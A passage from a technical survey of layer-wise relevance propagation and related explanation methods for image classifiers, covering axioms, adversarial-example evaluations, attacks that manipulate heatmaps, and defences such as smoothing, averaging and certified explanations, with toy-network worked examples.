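| Sensitivity (a) | If an input alone differs from its reference value and the output differs too, its relevance is not zero | Depends on the rule |
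| Sensitivity (b) | An input that never affects the output has zero relevance | Depends on the rule |
| Implementation invariance | Networks that compute the same function have the same maps | Only with standard rules and no biases |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable inputs with equal values have equal relevance | No |

The three unconditional entries are overstated. As the previous section showed, the epsilon rule and biases can both break completeness, and the basic rule breaks continuity.

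A small addition to the example network shows that the positive-only rule breaks linearity and two of the conditional properties. A third input, x3 = 2, feeds two identical neurons, h3 = h4 = ReLU(x3), with output weights 1 and −1. Their contributions always cancel, so x3 never affects the score. Under the basic rule, x3 correctly receives 2 − 2 = 0. Under the positive-only rule, h1 contributes 3 and h3 contributes 2, so they receive 0.6 and 0.4 of the score. The inputs x1, x2 and x3 then receive 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

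An input that the network effectively ignores now ties for the highest relevance, which violates sensitivity (b). The network still computes the same function, but the relevances of x1 and x2 have changed, which violates implementation invariance. Linearity also fails, because the added part has a score of zero and therefore a map of zeros on its own, so adding it should not have changed the relevances.

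Sarpong and Commey also list LRP as passing the weight-randomisation test, but the evidence they give concerns only the epsilon rule. They also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no method can satisfy three desirable criteria at once, namely linearity, completeness and one similar to faithfulness.

### What to report with a map

Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, reviewed more than 100 studies of networks that analyse tissue slides. They recommend LRP for estimating how much each part of a slide contributed to a prediction. But they say a relevance map alone is not enough to show that a region influenced the prediction, and that the user must change the region and check whether the prediction changes.

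Innani and colleagues ask users to state the propagation rules and to measure faithfulness with ROAR or with *insertion and deletion curves*, which track the score as the user adds or removes regions in order of relevance. To keep the altered slides realistic, users should blur a region, fill it with neighbouring tissue or vary its colour rather than paint it black. They should also publish at least one gradient-based and one perturbation-based map together and describe where they disagree. Agreement strengthens the evidence, while disagreement may come from a quirk of one method or from a case that a pathologist should review.

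Sarpong and Commey's checklist adds the exact output that the map explains (such as a class score or a probability), the result of a randomisation test, and a measure of the map's stability. It also includes how the user processed the map for display, which can change the conclusion. Binder and colleagues mention that integrated gradients fails the randomisation test when the tester discards the signs and passes when the tester keeps them. In the small network, displaying absolute values would turn the basic rule's (−2, 3) into (2, 3) and hide that x1 counts against class A.

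## What happens to a relevance map when an attack changes the decision

The tests in the previous section damage the input or the network and record what happens to the score or the map. An adversarial example allows a gentler test, because it changes the network's answer but leaves the picture almost intact. Dieter and Zisgen (2023), in *Evaluation of the Explanatory Power Of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation using Adversarial Examples*, used such pairs to judge LRP. Their argument has the following steps:

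1. A network that gives two different answers has different reasons for them.
2. A good explanation shows the reasons for an answer.
3. The network gives different answers to an image and to its adversarial version.
4. A good method should therefore produce clearly different maps for the two.

None of the LRP rules tested produced maps that distinguished the two decisions, whether the comparison used the maps' contour lines or the statistics of the relevances. If different decisions should produce distinguishable maps, LRP fails to explain at least one of the two.

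### Five kinds of map on one network

Wagner (2024), in *Analyse von Saliency Map Methoden mittels Adversarial Examples*, repeated Dieter and Zisgen's test with the same network, attacked images and LRP program. The network classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, which measure 32 by 32 pixels. It has six convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and it gets 89% of the test images right. Dieter and Zisgen had used Szegedy and colleagues' optimisation procedure to make about 77,400 adversarial examples from some 8,900 images, up to nine per image, one for each wrong class. They ranked the pixels by relevance and measured how much the ranks changed under attack. According to Wagner, they saw no notable differences, and the maps seemed to mark mainly edges in every image.

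Wagner compared three LRP settings, each using a single rule throughout the network: the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 (the positive-only rule), the same rule with α = 2, and the epsilon rule with ε = 1. Wagner also included the plain gradient and *Grad-CAM*, which adds up the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, weighting each by its average gradient, and then drops negative values. The Grad-CAM maps are coarse, with 8 by 8 cells.

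The main new measure was the *Wasserstein distance*, which treats each map as a heap of relevance and computes the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other:

W = min Σ_i Σ_j d_ij · m_ij,

where m_ij is the amount moved from pixel i to pixel j and d_ij is the distance between them. Moving a fifth of the relevance by five pixels, for example, costs 1. A second version measures distance in ranks instead of pixels. Wagner first set all negative relevance to zero and rescaled every map to add up to 1, then divided each result by the largest possible distance.

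The table below shows medians, except in the last column, which is a share of all adversarial examples. Similar maps have a high rank correlation, low Wasserstein distances and many pixels in common.

| Method | Rank correlation | Wasserstein (pixels) | Wasserstein (ranks) | Top 10% of pixels in common | Top pixel still in top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 16% | 21% |
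| Plain gradient | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 21% | 33% |
| LRP, α = 1 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 67% | 82% |
| LRP, α = 2 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 45% | 63% |
| LRP, ε = 1 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 43% | 69% |

By Dieter and Zisgen's argument, the best method is the one whose maps differ most. Grad-CAM is best in four of the columns, but by rank correlation LRP with ε = 1 is best and Grad-CAM comes second to last. LRP with α = 1 comes last in every column except the pixel version of the Wasserstein distance, where the plain gradient does worse.

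The measures disagree because they count different things. In the median plain-gradient map, 90% of the total is spread over 70% of the pixels, compared with 11% for LRP with ε = 1. Turning one diffuse map into another requires moving values only short distances, so the Wasserstein distance is small even though the two maps look different. Rank correlation gives every pixel equal weight, including the many with hardly any relevance. The maps for ε = 1 differ mostly in those pixels, while the top tenths of their pixels overlap by 43%, more than four times what chance would produce. Grad-CAM gave a map of zeros for 960 of the original images, and Wagner had to leave these out.

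Some relevance values are also suspiciously large or small. With α = 2, a single pixel in one picture of a cat received a relevance of about 3·10²¹. The rule can at most triple the total absolute relevance at each layer, because α and β have absolute values of 2 and 1. Even if all 27 layers in Wagner's list did this, the total would grow by a factor of less than 10¹³, so the class score would have to be in the hundreds of millions. More likely, the program divided by numbers close to zero. With ε = 1, the positive relevance in the same picture totals only about 0.015, which suggests that such a large ε absorbed nearly all of the score. Rescaling makes the totals equal but cannot repair a pattern that these errors have distorted.

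### Two correct maps can look alike

An attack can change the decision without changing the relevance map much. In the small network, the attack from (2, 1) to (2.3, 0.7) changes the answer from A to B, but the basic rule's map moves only from (−2, 3) to (−2.3, 2.1). In both maps, x1 counts against A and x2 counts for it. The attack changes the balance between them, so the relevances add up to 1 before the attack and −0.2 after it. Both maps are correct, because the score near these points is exactly −x1 + 3·x2 and each relevance is one term of that sum.

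An attack can change the class of an image while changing the relevance of each input value only slightly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Suppose their relevances add up to class A's lead over the runner-up, which is 1. If an attack lowers each relevance by 0.0004, the lead falls by about 1.23 and the class changes. If typical relevances are a hundred times larger than 0.0004, hardly anyone could tell the maps before and after the attack apart.

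Samek and colleagues say that LRP explains how a score differs from the neutral state, where the score is zero. The sign and total of the map are therefore part of the explanation, and Wagner's preparation removes both. In the small network, setting negative values to zero gives (0, 3) and (0, 2.1). Rescaling turns both into (0, 1), so the Wasserstein distance between them is zero even though the decision has changed.

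The outcome also depends on which score the map explains. The numbers above explain A's lead over B at both points. If we instead explain the winning class each time, the second map becomes (2.3, −2.1), which turns into (1, 0) after the same preparation. The two maps are now as different as they can be, although the input, the network and the rule haven't changed.

Another difficulty is that most classifiers have a separate score for each class. We can split the small network's score into a score for A, equal to h1, and a score for B, equal to 2·h2. The attack leaves A's score at 3 and raises B's from 2 to 3.2. The map for A changes from (2, 1) to (2.3, 0.7), but it cannot show why the decision changed, because A's score did not fall. The map for the winning class, which is A before the attack and B after it, changes from (2, 1) to (4.6, −1.4), and x1 has the highest relevance in both. Only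 the difference between the two classes' maps after the attack, (−2.3, 2.1) for A minus B, accounts for the new decision. A fair version of Dieter and Zisgen's test would explain that difference before and after the attack, and keep the signs and totals.

This defence of LRP does not cover every rule. Sixt and colleagues proved that the positive-only rule's maps converge in deep networks, so they would stay alike even if the reasons for the decision had changed completely. This probably explains part of the 0.82 in Wagner's table. Computing the maps for two classes on the same unaltered image would be a simple control to separate the two explanations. If those maps already look alike, the attack adds no information about the rule.

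### Different maps may only be unstable

Noise can make a method do well on this test, as it can on the randomisation test, so the comparison has to include small perturbations that don't change the decision.

Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2021), in *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks*, provide something close to this. They measure how many of the most relevant pixels survive an attack:

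k-LRP(x, x′) = |Top_k(R(x)) ∩ Top_k(R(x′))| / k,

where Top_k picks the k percent of pixels whose relevance has the largest absolute value. A score of 1 means that the attack left this group unchanged. In the small network, with k = 50, the group contains only x2 at (2, 1) but only x1 at (2.3, 0.7), because 2.3 is larger than 2.1. The score is 0 for the same pair of maps that Wagner's preparation made identical.

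Carbone and colleagues attacked 500 test images from each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They used FGSM and PGD with changes of up to 0.2 and computed the maps with the epsilon, gamma and positive-only rules. In ordinary networks, the overlap was low even when the attack failed and the predicted probabilities barely changed. The overlap also did not differ significantly between images that resisted the attack and images that did not, so a changed map did not indicate a changed decision in these networks.

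That result seems to contradict Wagner's, where LRP maps kept much of their top tenth, but differences between the experiments could explain this. Dieter and Zisgen's attack searches for the smallest change that alters the decision, while Carbone and colleagues allowed a large fixed one. Wagner also discarded negative relevance, but Carbone and colleagues used its absolute value.

Dieter and Zisgen count a high overlap between the maps before and after an attack as a failure to explain, whereas Carbone and colleagues count it as robustness. Both can be right in different cases. A user usually wants the map to stay the same when an attack fails, but something in the map has to change when the attack succeeds. In the small network, only the total relevance changed.

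Carbone and colleagues mainly asked whether *Bayesian neural networks* have more stable relevance maps. Such a network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. To classify an image, the program draws several sets of weights and averages the answers, and it can average the relevance maps in the same way. The Bayesian networks had considerably higher overlap than ordinary and adversarially trained networks of the same design on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but only modestly higher on CIFAR-10. Their overlap was also higher when the attack changed the predicted probabilities less, which is close to what Dieter and Zisgen asked of LRP.

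The proposed explanation is that realistic images fill only a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values, and training fixes how the score changes along that surface but not how it changes away from it. Suppose that all the data for the small network lay on the line from the origin through (2, 1). A second network with the score 1.8·x1 − 2.6·x2 would agree with f everywhere on that line, but its basic map at (2, 1) is (3.6, −2.6), while that of f is (−2, 3). These maps mostly show the arbitrary slope away from the line, which an attack exploits. Averaging the two networks cancels the arbitrary parts and gives the map (0.8, 0.2). The averaged network also resists the attack: at (2.3, 0.7) its score is 1.06 and its map is (0.92, 0.14).

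Carbone and colleagues prove that this cancellation is exact on average for an infinitely wide Bayesian network with unlimited training data. They suggest that CIFAR-10 has too few images for its complexity to come close to those conditions. They also consider Bayesian networks unsuitable for large applications at present because accurate ones are very hard to train on complex data.

### Attacks on a known part of the image

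A tester who compares whole relevance maps still does not know what the correct map would have been. *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks* (Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer, 2019) avoids this problem by letting the attack change only one region of the image. If the network then gives a wrong answer, that region caused the change, and a tester can check whether the explanation highlights that region.

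They took their own photographs, so that none could have been in the training data of Inception v3, the image classifier they attacked. A program divided each photograph into regions by colour, and they attacked up to ten of the largest regions separately with a repeated version of FGSM. They aimed every attack at the class "wolf spider" and produced 608 adversarial examples. Because they attacked different regions of the same photograph, a method that always highlighted the most striking object would be right for only some of the attacks.

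The researchers compared the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and *LIME*, which varies patches of the image and fits a simple linear model to the network's responses. For each example, they selected sets of the most relevant pixels in 20 sizes and measured how much each set overlapped with the attacked region. LIME had a mean rank of 1.36 out of 3, guided backpropagation 2.06 and the plain gradient 2.58. All three clearly beat a random choice of pixels. The researchers did not include LRP in the comparison.

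LIME had an advantage because it selects whole patches, and the attacked regions were also patches of similar colour. The two segmentation programs differed, however, so a perfect match was almost impossible. According to *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations* (2022), patches and single pixels are hard to compare fairly. Guided backpropagation's second place also calls for caution, because its maps hardly depend on a network's top layers. It may have found the attacked region because the added pattern strongly activates the lower layers.

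Even a correct map can fail this test. Göpfert and colleagues point out that pixels outside the region can still contribute to the new class. Suppose an attacker may change only x2 and lowers it from 1 to 0.6. At (2, 0.6) the small network's score is −0.2 and the answer is B. The basic map for B's lead is (2, −1.8), which attributes B to x1, although the attacker changed only x2. The attack worked by weakening the evidence for A. The difference between the maps for A's lead before and after the attack is (0, −1.2), which does identify x2. Subtraction works this neatly only if no hidden neuron switches on or off between the two inputs.

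### Flagging attacked inputs

A deployed system has no original image for comparison, so a detector has to find something unusual in the map of the altered image alone. *SmoothLRP* (Raulf, Däubener and colleagues, 2021) makes 50 copies of an image, adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each, and averages their LRP maps. Raulf and colleagues developed the method to make maps less noisy, but noticed that relevances varied more from copy to copy for adversarial examples than for ordinary images, possibly because the noise partly destroys the finely tuned pattern that the attack depends on.

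Raulf and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 using the epsilon rule with an ε of 10⁻⁹, which makes it practically the basic rule. PGD succeeded on 253 of 300 ImageNet photographs. They set a threshold for the average variance using 20 other images and their attacked versions, and this threshold flagged 138 of the 253, or 55%. To restore the correct label, they painted white the 1,000 pixels whose relevance varied most and repeated this until the network's answer changed. The new answer was correct for 44 images, or 32% of those flagged and 17% of all successful attacks.

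Raulf and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they report neither a false-alarm rate nor a comparison with a simpler detector. The false-alarm rate determines whether a detector is usable. If 5% of ordinary images also exceeded the threshold and one image in 1,000 were an attack, the detector would flag about 55 attacks and 4,995 ordinary images among 100,000 images. A comparison matters because the network's predictions for adversarial examples also varied more under noise, so a tester could perhaps detect attacks as well from the predictions alone, without computing relevance.

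None of the attacks in this experiment took the detector into account. In the small network, even an ordinary attack escapes the detector. The points (2, 1) and (2.3, 0.7) lie in the same linear region, so at both points noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 makes the relevance of x1 vary by 0.05 and that of x2 by 0.15. The detector can catch an attack only if it moves the input to a place where the gradient is more erratic. An attacker who knows the defence can add the variance of the map to the loss and look for a change to the input that keeps this variance low, which is an adaptive attack as described earlier.

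In *Heat and Blur*, Brama and Grinshpoun (2020) combine feature visualisation with changes to the input to protect already trained networks. Another defence uses LRP to find the hidden neurons, rather than the pixels, that matter for ordinary inputs. It then trains a classifier to recognise inputs whose important neurons form an unusual pattern. In *DeepProv*, Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues (2025) object that this defence discards every neuron to which LRP gives little relevance, and that it only detects attacks without repairing the network.

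### Repairing the neurons an attack uses

DeepProv, which does not use LRP, records as a graph which neurons are active for each input and how strongly. A second network learns to distinguish the graphs of ordinary inputs from those of adversarial ones, with 99% accuracy. An explanation method then shows which neurons and connections in the graph the second network used to detect the attack.

The repair changes activations while the network runs and leaves the weights unchanged. If a neuron is active only under attack, DeepProv switches it off. For other suspicious neurons, it replaces the activation with a value typical of ordinary inputs. DeepProv tests each repair and keeps it only if the accuracy gained on attacked inputs exceeds the accuracy lost on ordinary ones.

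Ben Hmida and colleagues built a separate set of repairs for each of six attacks and tested every set against all six. The following table shows two sets for each of two image classifiers. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under any of the six attacks.

| Network and repair | Ordinary images | PGD | Weakest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no repair | 97.7% | 3.5% | 3.5% (PGD) |
| MNIST, built for PGD | 97.0% | 74.6% | 39.3% (Square Attack) |
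| MNIST, built for Square Attack | 97.6% | 5.9% | 5.9% (PGD) |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet18, no repair | 87.9% | 3.1% | 0.8% (SIT) |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet18, built for PGD | 84.7% | 63.3% | 9.1% (SIT) |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet18, built for FGSM | 84.5% | 65.9% | 12.0% (SIT) |

Repairs greatly improve accuracy against the attack they were built for. In a malware-detection network, for example, accuracy under attack rose from 52.6% to 87.9%, with almost no loss on ordinary files. Repairing just one layer raised accuracy under attack by about 55 percentage points on average across the networks, and the early layers contributed most.

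The last column, however, is the relevant one for robust accuracy. In that column, the best single set of repairs reaches 40.5% on MNIST (the set built for FGSM) and 12.0% on ResNet18. Even these figures may overstate robust accuracy, because different attacks can succeed on different images.

For ResNet18, DeepProv also needs a detector that decides when to apply the repairs, which gives an attacker another component to fool. The six attacks were general-purpose methods not designed to get past the repairs. An attacker who knows which neurons DeepProv overwrites, and with what values, could include those steps when calculating the gradient or look for an input change that works through the other neurons.

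## Small input changes that alter the explanation but not the decision

In Carbone and colleagues' experiments, the set of most relevant pixels often changed even when the attack failed to change the network's answer. An attacker can also aim for this result with an *explanation attack*, a small change to the input that greatly alters its relevance map but not the network's answer.

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) describes a doctor who uses a heatmap to decide where to take a biopsy. If someone has shifted the heatmap, the doctor will sample the wrong place, even though the network may correctly classify the tissue as malignant. The attacker could also be the person the decision is about. For example, a loan applicant could alter an application so that the lender's network appears to have relied on a forbidden characteristic.

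### What has to change and what has to stay the same

*When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) classifies attacks by whether they change the class, the explanation or both. In every case, the altered input must look the same to a person.

| Attack | Network's answer | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial example | Must change | May change or not |
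| Explanation attack | Must stay the same | Must change |
| Explanation-preserving attack | Must change | Must stay the same |
| Joint attack | Must change | Must change |

A person who sees both the picture and the answer can often spot an ordinary adversarial example, because the answer is plainly wrong. After an explanation attack, the answer is still right, so only the map can make the person suspicious. An explanation-preserving attack instead exploits people's tendency to trust a decision when its map looks stable and sensible. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) shows that explanation-preserving attacks work on networks that classify time series such as heart recordings.

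Ghorbani and colleagues state the explanation attack as an optimisation problem:

maximise D( R(x), R(x + δ) ), where ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and F(x + δ) = F(x).

R(x) is the map for input x, D measures how much two maps differ, and the other symbols have the same meanings as for ordinary attacks. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows in theory that someone who controls the network instead of the input can also train it to give misleading explanations.

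### Moving the map, or choosing it

Ghorbani and colleagues used an iterative attack much like PGD, except that each step increases the difference between the maps instead of the loss. One version lowers the relevance of the pixels that initially ranked highest, another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third concentrates relevance in a region the attacker chooses. In one photograph, which the network correctly classified as a trailer truck, they moved the relevance from the truck to a cloud above it.

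"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" reports attacks on three explanation methods: the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. The tests used 512 ImageNet photographs and a small classifier called SqueezeNet, and were repeated on a CIFAR-10 network. All three methods were vulnerable, with integrated gradients the hardest to attack. The paper does not test LRP under that name, but a smaller experiment on 100 photographs covers deep Taylor decomposition, the theory behind LRP's positive-only rule.

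Even random changes altered the explanations, though far less effectively than the deliberate attacks. When every value moved up or down at random by 8 brightness steps, the 1,000 most relevant pixels before and after the change overlapped by less than 30% on average for all three methods.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, set themselves a harder task. Their altered image must satisfy three conditions: the output for every class stays about the same, the map closely matches a target map chosen in advance, and the change is too small to see. They searched for such images by minimising

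‖R(x′) − R_target‖² + γ·‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where g is the list of the network's outputs and γ sets how strictly they must stay constant. This search needs the rate at which the map changes with the input. For gradient maps of a ReLU network that rate is zero almost everywhere, because the gradient is constant within each linear region. Both research groups therefore replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation during the search, then tested the finished image on the original network.

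Dombrowski and colleagues attacked six methods: the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, pattern attribution (which multiplies the weights by patterns learned from data) and LRP. Their version of LRP used the positive-only rule in every layer except the input layer, where a related rule accounts for the lowest and highest permitted pixel values. For each method, they altered 100 ImageNet photographs classified by VGG-16, using the map of another photograph as the target. For example, they altered a picture of a dog so that it produced the map of a cat picture.

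They measured success with SSIM, Pearson correlation and mean squared error, comparing the new map with the target and the altered image with the original. By all three measures, the maps closely resembled their targets and the images had hardly changed. The classification never changed, and the median change in the outputs was about 0.001. The attack also worked on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121, though the measurements for those networks are for the gradient method. The additional evidence for LRP comes from a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10.

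Two maps made with the same method often look somewhat alike even without an attack, which inflates these similarity scores. In *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, Rieger and Hansen (2020) corrected for this by subtracting the similarity before the attack. On 100 images classified by VGG-16, the attack still raised the correlation between the LRP map and its target by 0.81. LRP was about as easy to manipulate as the gradient methods, whose correlations rose by 0.74 to 0.82.

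Researchers have since extended explanation attacks to networks that process images and text together, as in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026).

### Kinks in the network's function

A ReLU network's output is continuous, but its gradient jumps where a neuron switches on or off, and so do the relevances computed with the basic rule. In the small network, this happens at the line x1 = x2, as the earlier example near (1, 1) showed.

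An attacker who crosses this line from (1, 1.05) to (1.05, 1) changes each input by only 0.05. The score falls from 2.05 to 1.95, and the answer is still A. But the gradient jumps from (1, 1) to (−1, 3), and the basic rule's map changes from (1, 1.05) to (−1.05, 3).

An attacker can even keep the score exactly constant. At (1.1, 1.05) the hidden neurons output 2.15 and 0.05, which gives 2.05 again, and the map is (−1.1, 3.15). The points where f = 2.05 form a line that runs down from (1, 1.05) to (1.025, 1.025), then bends and rises to (1.1, 1.05). The gradient is at right angles to this line, so it turns by 63 degrees at the bend.

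Dombrowski and colleagues generalise this picture. In a network with many inputs, the points with the same score form a surface, and an attacker who moves along it changes the gradient's direction wherever the surface curves. To get a finite curvature, they replace ReLU with the *softplus* function,

softplus(z) = (1/β)·log(1 + exp(β·z)),

which rounds off the kink at zero and approaches ReLU as β grows. They then prove that

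‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ_max|·d(p, q) ≤ β·C·d(p, q).

Here p and q are two inputs with the same score, and n is the gradient divided by its length. λ_max is the strongest curvature of the surface near p, d is the shortest distance between p and q along the surface, and C depends on the weights. A map can therefore change a lot if the surface is sharply curved, or if d is much longer than the straight line between p and q.

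The bound assumes softplus activations, a gradient whose length stays above a minimum, and a surface that is connected near p. For a ReLU network β is infinite, so the bound sets no limit. It also covers only the normalised gradient. Dombrowski and colleagues expect a similar result for LRP based on their experiments, but do not prove it.

LRP differs from the gradient under some rules. In the small network, the positive-only map changes only from (1, 1.05) to (1.00, 0.95) between the two points. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) similarly reports that, for a network that computes the larger of two inputs, gradient maps jump where the inputs are equal, while LRP based on deep Taylor decomposition changes smoothly. Yet the attack on VGG-16 succeeded against almost the same form of LRP. A continuous map can still change very steeply, and each layer of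 a deep network can add to the change.

Ghorbani and colleagues explain the steepness by the number of inputs, much as Goodfellow and colleagues explained ordinary adversarial examples. The change in the gradient is approximately H·δ, where H, the *Hessian*, is the table of second derivatives of the score. If the score is a smooth function s of a single weighted sum w·x, then the change δ = ε·sign(w) alters every entry of the gradient by the relative amount

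ε · (Σ|w_i|) · s″(w·x) / s′(w·x),

which grows as more inputs contribute to the sum. In line with this, the small CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack than ImageNet photographs. In such a simple model, the direction that changes the map fastest is also the one that changes the score fastest. In deeper networks the two directions can be at right angles, which lets an attacker change the map without disturbing the answer.

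### Is the explanation at fault, or the network?

In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) argue that similar inputs should have similar explanations, since an explanation that fails for a slightly different input is of little use. They measure instability by the largest ratio of the change in the map to the change in the input near a given point. Between (1, 1.05) and (1.05, 1), this ratio is 40 for the basic rule and 1.4 for the positive-only rule. The basic rule's ratio grows without limit for pairs of points closer to the line x1 = x2. In one of the paper's examples, ResNet gave the class "bull mastiff" probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307 for two nearly identical photographs, but the gradient maps were very different.

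Ghorbani and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same kind of evidence. They argue that the gradient correctly describes the network's sensitivity at both inputs, so the maps differ because the network is fragile. This is true of the small network, where raising x1 increases the score at the first point and lowers it at the second.

A user might want to know about more than sensitivity to tiny changes, so the following table adds a removal test, which sets one input at a time to zero.

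| | At (1, 1.05) | At (1.05, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.05 | 1.95 |
| Basic rule | (1, 1.05) | (−1.05, 3) |
| Positive-only rule | (1, 1.05) | (1.00, 0.95) |
| Fall in score when x1 or x2 is removed | (1, 3.05) | (0.95, 3) |

Removing a given input has nearly the same effect at both points, so by this measure the network has hardly changed and the basic rule exaggerates the difference. The basic rule's relevance matches the effect of removal only for x1 at the first point and only for x2 at the second. The positive-only rule is stable but badly understates x2 at both points. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) likewise warns that explanation maps for image classifiers can be very stable and still point to a misleading region.

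Testers therefore can't tell from instability alone whether the explanation is at fault. For a real network, they could run the removal test on the manipulated image. If removing the newly highlighted pixels lowers the score most, the network depends on them in that image. If removing the originally highlighted pixels still lowers the score more, the map is wrong.

For Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, how stable an explanation should be depends on the user's purpose. An engineer debugging a network needs an exact account of what influenced the output, including erratic influences. Someone who wants to understand the network and the phenomenon it models needs to know which influences persist across nearby inputs, and may want the explanation to be more stable than the network.

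Tan and Tian (2023) prove in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* that a network's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations. A robust network therefore has robust explanations without smoothing. For other networks, smoothing makes the explanations more robust but can make them less faithful. Tan and Tian prove this trade-off for *SmoothGrad*, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an input.

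### Smoother activations

Because the curvature bound is proportional to β, Dombrowski and colleagues suggest computing the map with softplus and a small β, around 1, while the original network still makes the decisions. For manipulated images, this largely restored the original maps, including LRP maps. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed map directly, but with much less success. The method needs one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each.

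In the small network with β = 1, the gradient is (−0.09, 1.86) at (1, 1.05) and (−0.14, 1.91) at (1.05, 1), so the jump has almost disappeared. But near the first point, raising x1 increases the original network's score at a rate of 1, so the x1 component of the smoothed gradient has the wrong sign.

Rieger and Hansen object that such a map explains a different network from the one that made the decision. The two networks can even make different decisions. At (2.2, 0.8), the original score is 0.2, which means A, while the softplus version gives −0.19, which means B.

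In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) avoid this objection by training the network with softplus from the start. They also prove that, even if the score changes, the gradient can change by at most the largest size of the Hessian times the length of the path between the inputs. Since this size depends on the weights as well as on β, they add weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. They also penalise the Hessian itself. Computing it exactly would take one backward pass per pixel, so they estimate its size from random directions, using two passes for each.

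On CIFAR-10, networks trained with all three measures had the most stable maps. However, most of the evidence comes from tests with random noise, which are easier to pass than a deliberate attack. The networks were up to 88% accurate. All three measures require training a new network, so they can't be applied to a finished product.

### Averaging several explanations

Rieger and Hansen leave the network unchanged and average the maps from the gradient, guided backpropagation and LRP, after scaling each map to sum to 1. An attack on one method transfers poorly to the others, so an attacker has to manipulate all three maps at once. The table shows the results when the attacker knows which methods are in the average. In the last column, the attacker tried to remove all relevance from a square in the middle of the image.

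| Map attacked | Rise in correlation with target | Rise in overlap of top 10% of pixels | Relevance left in the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.74 | 0.40 | 6% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | 4% |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 | 1% |
| Average of three | 0.54 | 0.24 | 14% |

Averaging helps, but the attacker still removed 86% of the relevance from the square. The attacks on the average also altered the images less than the attacks on single methods did. Rieger and Hansen see this as further evidence of robustness, but it could also mean that a more aggressive attack would have done better.

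They also show mathematically that, if a true map exists, the squared error of the average map is never larger than the average of the individual methods' squared errors, though it may be larger than that of the best method. In the small network, averaging the scaled basic and positive-only maps at (1.05, 1) gives (−0.01, 1.01). The jump is half as large as under the basic rule, but x1 appears irrelevant even though removing it lowers the score by 0.95.

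### Certificates for single pixels

None of these remedies guarantees that a stronger attack will fail. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, provide a guarantee by applying the method that certifies predictions to each pixel of a map:

1. Choose a percentage K, and label the top K% of pixels in a map "important" and the rest "unimportant".
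2. Add random noise to the image many times, and compute and label a new map each time.
3. Certify a pixel's label if the pixel would receive it in more than a share τ of all noisy copies. Otherwise, abstain.

With noise of standard deviation σ, the certified labels stay the same under any change to the image whose L2 length is below R = σ·Φ⁻¹(τ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Anani and colleagues mostly used σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, which gives R = 0.15 × 0.674 = 0.10. They used 100 noisy copies of each image and set the statistical confidence at 99.9%.

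The certificate covers only a pixel's rank, so the pixel's relevance can still change. In the small network under the basic rule, x2 ranks above x1 in almost every noisy copy of (1, 1.05), so both labels can be certified within a distance of 0.10. Yet the relevance of x1 has the opposite sign at (1.05, 1), which is only 0.07 away. The positive-only rule is steadier but receives no certificate, because its two relevances are nearly equal and x2 ranks first in only 59% of noisy copies.

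Anani and colleagues compared 12 explanation methods on 100 ImageNet photographs and five classifiers, but did not run LRP on the one transformer. For maps of the input pixels, RISE, which covers an image with random masks and records how the output responds, had the largest share of certified pixels. LRP came second, and the other methods that pass a signal backwards through the network had almost no certified pixels. Removing the pixels certified as important for RISE or LRP also lowered the network's confidence most steeply. The LRP version used the positive-only rule in most convolutional layers, so some of its stability may come from that rule's weak dependence on the later layers.

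The guarantee covers only very small changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 length of 0.10 spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels changes each value by about a fifteenth of a brightness step. Changing every value by 8 steps, the limit in many of Ghorbani and colleagues' attacks, gives a length of about 12. Raising τ to 0.95 increases R to 0.25, but no method had any certified pixels at that setting, because 100 copies are too few to establish such a high share.

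More copies require more computation. LRP needs 100 maps for each certificate, and RISE needs 600,000 runs of the network because it uses 6,000 masks per map. A certified map can also be useless. When Anani and colleagues computed maps for the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels, the gradient and guided backpropagation had the highest certification rates, but their maps were nearly constant grids that located objects no better than chance.

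## Using relevance to generate test inputs

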